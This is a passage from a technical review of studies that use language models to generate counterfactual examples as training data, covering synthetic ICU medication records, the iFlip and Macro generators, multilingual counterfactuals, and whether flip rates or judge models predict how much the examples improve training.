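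The results also depend on the measure of realism. Revise's images scored highest on a measure of how well an image fits among its neighbours in the real data, but the original classifier was less confident about them than about any other method's images. As training data, they ranked third for digits and second for sketches.

### Records that pass for real

The clearest case of filling an empty region comes from medicine. In *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to improve how well a model recommends rarely prescribed medicines for intensive-care patients. They used the language model GPT-4o to write 30 new patient records for each medicine. For each new record, they gave GPT-4o the records of three random patients who had never had the medicine. GPT-4o chose the patient most likely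 to need it, then changed the diagnoses, procedures and other medicines in that patient's record to fit.

To guide the changes, they also gave GPT-4o a list of items that appear unusually often with the medicine. They ranked the items by relative risk, which is how common an item is among admissions with the medicine divided by how common it is among admissions without it. A diagnosis found in 40% of admissions with the medicine and 1% of those without it has a relative risk of 40.

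The edits are far from minimal. In one example, the target was a non-opioid painkiller for a woman giving birth. GPT-4o also added an abnormal fetal heart rate, an induced labour, a caesarean, a laxative and a code for the outcome of the birth. These additions make the prescription more believable, but someone comparing the two records would struggle to tell which difference was the reason for the painkiller.

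To check whether the records were believable, Kang and colleagues ran a blind test with 50 real and 50 generated ones. A licensed expert identified 45% correctly, and six language models scored between 50% and 61%. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so neither the expert nor the models could reliably tell the records apart. This suggests that the generated records are believable, although only one person judged them. The test doesn't show that the medicine was right for the patient, which is what the recommender has to learn.

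They trained the recommender with and without the generated records. They also tested first training it to summarise patient records, using summaries that GPT-4o had written while generating the new records. The table gives F1 as a percentage on one of their two hospital datasets, with medicines split into four groups by how often doctors prescribed them.

| Training | Rarest | Second rarest | Second most common | Most common |
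|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records only | 15.4 | 32.3 | 44.0 | 72.6 |
| With generated records | 18.2 | 34.3 | 45.8 | 72.8 |
| With summarising practice | 19.1 | 34.5 | 45.8 | 72.8 |
| With both | 20.6 | 35.7 | 48.3 | 73.5 |

Used alone, the generated records added 2.8 points for the rarest medicines and only 0.2 for the most common, as expected if they were filling a gap. Combined with the summarising practice, they added a further 1.5 points for the rarest group, which is within the variation between the three training runs.

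GPT-4o did badly when it recommended medicines itself, with an F1 of 1.9 on the rarest group. The records it wrote still helped, perhaps because describing a patient who might need a given medicine is easier than picking the right medicine for a given patient.

It is still unclear whether the records had to be believable to help. Kang and colleagues report no comparison with less believable records, or with duplicated records of real patients who had received the rare medicines. Some or all of the gain could come simply from having more examples of those medicines.

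## Whether better explanation scores mean better training data

If explanation scores also predicted how useful a counterfactual is for training, researchers could choose training data with a quick calculation instead of training a classifier on every batch. This can be checked against three studies from 2026, in which researchers had language models write counterfactuals, scored them as explanations, and then used them as training data.

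### Scores and accuracy side by side

*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes iFlip, a generator in which a language model edits a text so that a BERT classifier will give it a chosen label. If the first edit fails, the language model gets feedback and revises the text up to five times, stopping as soon as the classifier gives the chosen label. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, the words that influenced the classifier most, or the language model's own written critique.

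They compared iFlip with three other generators. FIZLE asks a language model for a minimal edit that changes the label. CGG also tells the model which quarter of the words matter most to the classifier. In Causal What-Ifs, the language model revises its own edits without feedback from the classifier.

*Macro* trains the generator instead. A language model writes ten counterfactuals for each input, aiming to flip its own prediction. Each counterfactual gets 1 point for reaching the target label, up to 1 point for how decisively the model's scores shift, and up to 1 point for staying close to the original wording. With equal weights, a counterfactual that reaches the target label with a raw score 2 higher than the original label's and changes 30% of the characters gets 1 + 0.88 + 0.70 = 2.58. One that doesn't flip the prediction, but lowers the original label's raw score by 1 and changes only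 5% of the characters, gets 0 + 0.73 + 0.95 = 1.68. The model then learns to prefer the highest-scoring of the ten to the lowest. The baselines are DG-CF, which prompts the untrained model, and a supervised version that learns only from the highest-scoring examples.

In the table, OLMo2-7B wrote the counterfactuals for film reviews (IMDb) and news stories (AG News), and iFlip used written critiques. Gemma3-12B wrote the counterfactuals for Bible verses (TAXI1500) in seven languages. Similarity measures how close each counterfactual is in meaning to its original, where 1 means identical. Flip rates and similarity scores are comparable only within a task.

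| Task | Generator | Predictions flipped | Similarity | Accuracy, originals only | Accuracy with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | FIZLE | 58.5% | 0.58 | 77.9% | 79.9% |
| Film reviews | CGG | 88.5% | 0.84 | 77.9% | 61.4% |
| Film reviews | Causal What-Ifs | 89.0% | 0.80 | 77.9% | 91.9% |
| Film reviews | iFlip | 98.4% | 0.82 | 77.9% | 90.7% |
| News topics | FIZLE | 30.8% | 0.58 | 66.9% | 72.5% |
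| News topics | Causal What-Ifs | 40.0% | 0.61 | 66.9% | 73.5% |
| News topics | CGG | 51.0% | 0.38 | 66.9% | 46.3% |
| News topics | iFlip | 73.5% | 0.52 | 66.9% | 81.8% |
| Bible verses | Supervised version | 71% | 0.58 | 76.9% | 76.6% |
| Bible verses | DG-CF | 75% | 0.55 | 76.9% | 75.2% |
| Bible verses | Macro | 79% | 0.60 | 76.9% | 77.2% |

On film reviews, CGG and Causal What-Ifs flipped almost the same share of predictions, but training on CGG's reviews lowered accuracy by 16.5 points, while training on those from Causal What-Ifs raised it by 13.9. CGG's reviews also stayed closest to the originals, so the drop in accuracy could not have been predicted from its explanation scores. On news, there were signs of a problem, since CGG's stories had low similarity to the originals and were much harder for GPT-2 to predict than the other generators' stories.

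CGG's results may partly reflect failed training. On natural language inference, a classifier trained on CGG's edited premises and another trained on its edited hypotheses both scored 32.8% on ordinary examples and 33.4% on human-written counterfactuals. These matching scores could easily happen if both classifiers gave the same answer to every question.

### How well the flip rate ranks the generators

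The full comparison covers nine generators because it includes six versions of iFlip with different feedback. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the generators rank in the same order by flip rate and by accuracy, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation is 0.44 for film reviews, 0.67 for news, 0.88 for edited premises and 0.57 for edited hypotheses. With so few generators, only the correlation for premises is clearly stronger than chance.

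Much of the relationship between explanation scores and training data quality comes from the gap between iFlip and the other methods. Among the six iFlip versions alone, the correlation is 0.12 for film reviews and 0.03 for news.

The results for premises also show that a score can rank generators well even when none of them is useful. Training on the original inference data gave 40.9% accuracy, and adding edited premises from any of the nine generators lowered it. For hypotheses, the six iFlip versions flipped 74% to 83% of predictions, but only one improved accuracy, to 44.1%. Adding human-written hypotheses raised it to 58.4%.

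The best evidence that higher flip rates mean better training data comes from a test on BBC news, a different source from the one used for training. Wang, Wang and Feldhus report a strong correlation between flip rates on AG News and accuracy on news from other sources, and a moderate one for the other tasks. With Llama3.3-70B as the generator, the iFlip version with the highest flip rate, 90.0%, led to 69.5% accuracy on BBC news. The two versions with the lowest flip rate, 85.2%, led to 57.3% and 59.0%. Training on the originals alone gave 62.8%, so a flip rate of 85% wasn't high enough to help.

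OLMo2-7B, with flip rates of 73% to 80%, did even worse. Its counterfactuals raised accuracy on AG News by 11 to 15 points but lowered it on BBC news by 14 to 20 points, a drop that testing only on AG News would have missed.

In one small comparison, people's ratings matched the training results better than the flip rate did. Three people rated counterfactuals of ten news stories on a six-point scale. For overall satisfaction, they gave CGG 2.67, FIZLE 2.93 and iFlip 5.13. Accuracy after training followed the same order, whereas the flip rate puts CGG above FIZLE. Three raters and three generators are far too few to establish a pattern, but it would be easy to repeat the comparison on a larger scale.

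Wang, Wang and Feldhus also don't say which label they attach to each counterfactual, although it was presumably the generator's target label. If so, every failed edit in the training data probably had the wrong label, and a low flip rate would make the data worse for that reason alone.

### When every training example has already flipped

*Macro* avoids part of this problem by adding a counterfactual only if the model itself gives it the target label. All the added counterfactuals therefore flip the prediction, whichever generator produced them. A generator's original flip rate then mainly affects how many of its counterfactuals are added.

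The number of added counterfactuals doesn't seem to explain the results for Bible verses. On the test verses, DG-CF reached the target label about 65% of the time and Macro about 67%. If the rates were similar on the training verses, both methods added nearly the same number of counterfactuals. Of the two, only DG-CF lowered accuracy. The supervised version reached the target label less often than DG-CF but still beat it after training.

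The differences are small, though. In *Macro*, DG-CF lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on a second dataset, SIB200, which consists of sentences on seven topics, and by 1.7 points on Bible verses. The paper reports these as relative drops of 0.8% and 2.2%. Macro's own counterfactuals raised average accuracy from 92.5% to 93.1% on SIB200 and from 76.9% to 77.2% on Bible verses.

The percentages for individual languages are consistent with a test of 204 topic sentences and 111 verses, each in seven languages. Macro therefore gave nine more correct answers out of 1,428 on topics than training on the originals alone, and three more out of 777 on verses. DG-CF gave ten fewer on topics and 13 fewer on verses. Because the test repeats each sentence in translation, one difficult sentence can count several times. On verses, Macro improved accuracy in only three of the seven languages.

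*Macro* says that training on the originals had already captured most of the possible gain. This is plausible for topics, where accuracy had risen from 87.8% to 92.5%. On verses, accuracy had risen from 49.0% to 76.9%, but the model still got almost a quarter wrong, which left plenty of room for improvement.

The model's own labels may have been the main limit. Before fine-tuning, the model classified only about half of the original verses correctly, yet the filter used it to decide which edited verses had reached their target. Requiring the model's prediction to match the generator's target probably removed some mistakes, but the same language model produced both, so both could easily contain the same mistake about what counts as, say, "grace" or "faith".

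### Comparing languages and ways of generating

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* lets readers compare flip rates with training gains across six languages and three generators (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-27B and Llama3.3-70B). The flip rate is based on a multilingual BERT classifier's predictions, while the generator supplies the training labels.

Across the 18 combinations of generator and language, the correlation between flip rate and change in accuracy is 0.64 for natural language inference. It drops to 0.37 without Swahili, which had the lowest flip rates and the largest losses in accuracy. For topics, the correlation across all 18 is −0.19. Llama's Swahili counterfactuals flipped 91.2% of predictions, the most for any of its languages, but Swahili accuracy fell by 5 points. Qwen's Spanish counterfactuals flipped only 72.6%, the lowest rate for topics, and Spanish accuracy rose by 1 point.

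Each classifier was trained on one generator's counterfactuals in all six languages, so the 18 results don't come from separate experiments. An improvement in Spanish could come from the English counterfactuals.

Comparing two ways of generating counterfactuals avoids some of this difficulty. A language model can write a Hindi counterfactual directly, or write one in English and then translate it. On the inference task, translation didn't lower the average flip rate in the five languages other than English for any of the three generators, but the training results got worse with all three. With Llama, the flip rate rose from 39.9% to 46.4%, while the average gain in accuracy fell from 0.3 points to zero. With Gemma, the flip rate rose from 37.2% to 42.6%, and a gain of 0.2 points became a loss of 0.6. With Qwen, the flip rate hardly changed, and a gain of 0.5 points became a loss of 0.5.

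Translation also reduced similarity to the originals by an average of 15% across both tasks and made the text less fluent. A researcher who looked only at the flip rate would have chosen the wrong method, though considering similarity and fluency as well might have allowed them to predict the outcome.

Simple checks for obvious errors may be more useful than the flip rate. Generators sometimes returned the original text unchanged or wrote in the wrong language. Removing these cases from Qwen's inference data improved accuracy by 0.2 points in English, 0.4 in Arabic, 0.7 in German and 1.2 in Spanish. The study also reports gains of more than 2 points for Hindi and Swahili, but these are hard to interpret because the starting accuracies it gives for those two languages match the ones for the topic task.

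### Who decides whether the label has flipped

A flip rate also depends on the judge. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, compared 15 models as judges of counterfactuals from five generators. They were interested in true-label flips, so the judge's answer stood in for the correct one. They distinguished judges by their relationship to the generator:

- the generator itself
- another model from the same family, such as a larger version of Qwen
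- a distilled model, with the same design and size as the generator but further trained on the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1
- an independent model fine-tuned on the dataset in question
- an independent model without that fine-tuning

For comparison, 90 native English speakers labelled samples of 45 counterfactuals from each generator on each dataset.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues then trained a BERT classifier on 500 original texts and their counterfactuals, using each judge's labels in turn. The table gives averages over the five generators for AG News. The rows with a judge differ only in the labels given to the same texts.

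| Judge | Share judged to have flipped | Accuracy on ordinary news | Accuracy on counterfactuals labelled by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals added | None | 76.6% | 30.7% |
| The generator itself | 63.6% | 83.6% | 27.1% |
| Same family | 65.2% | 82.7% | 27.9% |
| Distilled | 61.4% | 84.3% | 28.3% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on AG News | 42.3% | 85.1% | 26.7% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on AG News | 38.7% | 86.6% | 26.8% |
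| Phi4-14B, not fine-tuned | 64.0% | 84.7% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-Large, not fine-tuned | 49.1% | 83.5% | 25.2% |

People judged that 73.3% of their samples had flipped. All the model judges gave lower rates, and RoBERTa's was little more than half as high. On film sentiment, the model judges overestimated the rate. For example, Llama3-70B judged that 85.6% of its own counterfactuals had flipped, while people put the figure at 42.2%.

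The independent judges without fine-tuning agreed best with people. Their flip rate was the closest to people's about twice as often as it was the most distant. Fine-tuned judges showed the reverse pattern, even though they were the most accurate on ordinary news, at about 95%. Even the best judges differed from people by an average of 22.8 points, so Wang, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that augmentation still needs human oversight.

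One counterfactual shows why the judgement is hard. The generator tried to turn a news story about the baseball pitcher Randy Johnson into business news. In the new version, Johnson strikes out "deals" instead of batters, over several "quarters" instead of innings, and the game takes place in the "National Exchange". A distilled judge recognised the pitcher and was uncertain, but chose "business". A story like this may have no correct label, in which case neither "sports" nor "business" would make it a good training example.

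The human labels aren't a perfect standard either. On natural language inference, annotators judged that all 450 sampled counterfactuals had flipped the label. That is hard to believe, because their agreement across the study was only moderate (0.55, where 1 is perfect). Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed the annotators.

They also argue that judges that agree better with people provide better labels for training. The evidence for this is weak. The rank correlation between a judge's agreement with people and accuracy on the human-labelled counterfactuals was 0.41 on AG News and weaker on the other two datasets. On ordinary news, the best labels came from RoBERTa and BERT, whose flip rates were the furthest from people's.

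Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these two judges helped because they resemble the BERT classifier trained on their labels. The judges' earlier training on AG News may matter more. Their labels could pass on some of what they learned from it, as a teacher's labels do in distillation, while the new classifier had only 500 original examples.

In the last column, every augmented classifier does worse than the one trained on originals alone. People thought that about 27% of the counterfactuals had kept their topic, so a classifier that ignored every edit and named the original topic would be right about that often. The augmented classifiers scored close to this, so they seem to have learned little about the edits. But on sentiment, every set of labels improved accuracy on the human-labelled counterfactuals, from 51.6% to between 52.3% and 60.0%.

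### What a high flip rate can hide

A generator with a higher flip rate can produce worse training data. Suppose one generator flips the classifier's prediction on 90 of 100 examples, but in 30 of those the classifier is wrong because the correct label hasn't changed. Another flips only 70, and the correct label changes in all of them. If researchers keep the flipped examples and label them with the classifier's new prediction, a third of the first generator's examples will be mislabeled, compared with none of the second's.

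Repeated attempts can widen this gap. A generator with a one-in-five chance of flipping a prediction will succeed at least once in six independent attempts about 74% of the time. iFlip relies partly on such retries. Even without feedback, it flipped 96.4% of predictions on film reviews and 74.2% on news, because it could keep trying until one attempt succeeded. This process accepts any edit that flips the prediction, whether the edit changes the correct answer or only exploits a weakness in the classifier.

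Some of iFlip's flips seem to depend on the particular classifier. When Wang, Wang and Feldhus tested the same news counterfactuals on RoBERTa instead of BERT, the flip rates of most iFlip versions dropped from 73–80% to 52–55%, while CGG's rose from 51.0% to 56.0%. CGG therefore scored slightly higher than those iFlip versions on RoBERTa, although it had produced far worse training data.

In one inference example, the premise describes a businessman silently meditating and the hypothesis says he is giving a heated interview. With the stopping rule off, the generator returned almost the same text five times, while the classifier alternated between "neutral" and "contradiction". With the rule on, the second attempt would have counted as a success, although the text had changed so little that the correct answer must have stayed the same.

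A high flip rate can also result from having many possible labels. With seven equally common topics, replacing a sentence with an unrelated one would change its topic 86% of the time. The topic flip rates in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, including those for translated counterfactuals, were between 73% and 94%, so on their own they don't show whether sentences were carefully edited or simply replaced. The classifier was also unreliable in some languages. It labeled only 37.8% of the original Arabic sentences correctly, so a flipped prediction is weak evidence that an Arabic sentence's topic changed.

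Many studies count any change of prediction as a flip, even if it isn't the intended one. When *Macro* sampled English topic sentences from Qwen3-4B, 89.0% changed the model's prediction but only 14.8% reached the target label. Training on all of them with the target label would give about 85% of them a label that the model itself doesn't predict. For Gemma3-4B, the two figures were 59.2% and 52.4%, so it reached the target label far more often than Qwen3-4B despite a much lower flip rate.

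Translation is a more extreme case. Translating Gemma3-4B's English counterfactuals into Chinese changed 68.7% of predictions, slightly more than writing them directly in Chinese. But only 31.3% reached the target label, compared with 62.9% for direct writing, and the average edit distance was almost 23 times the length of the original. *Macro* attributes most of these excessive changes to translation artefacts.

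Adding a score for closeness should expose cases like this, but language models have trouble both flipping the answer and keeping the edit small. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne et al., 2025) found that language models explaining their own answers tend to make either large edits that flip the answer or small ones that don't. Both make poor explanations, but the new label is more likely to be correct for the large edits when they are used as training data. *Macro* reports a better balance after training the generator, with 12.6% more flips than DG-CF on average and slightly closer edits.

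Resembling human edits isn't a reliable sign of quality either. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanation methods, found that edits can resemble those people make and still fail to match the real causal process. For example, someone might change the job on a loan application from nurse to surgeon and leave everything else alone. The result reads well, but a surgeon would probably earn more and have trained for longer. A classifier that learned from many such applications could learn a false relationship between occupation and repayment.

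### The missing comparison between individual examples

None of these studies correlates scores with training gains example by example. Wang, Wang and Feldhus correlate rankings of feedback types, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues correlate rankings of generators and judges. The other two studies report averages for whole sets of counterfactuals. A generator's average flip rate could predict its average usefulness even if the counterfactuals that flipped a prediction were no more useful than those that didn't. This could happen, for example, if better language models both flip more predictions and write more fluently.

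A more direct test would be to take a high-scoring and a low-scoring counterfactual of each original, have people label both, and train one classifier on the high-scoring set and another on the low-scoring set. Both sets would have the same originals, number of examples and label quality, so any difference in accuracy would have to come from the edits. Howard and colleagues did something like this for edit size when they compared the most and least similar candidates for each film review.
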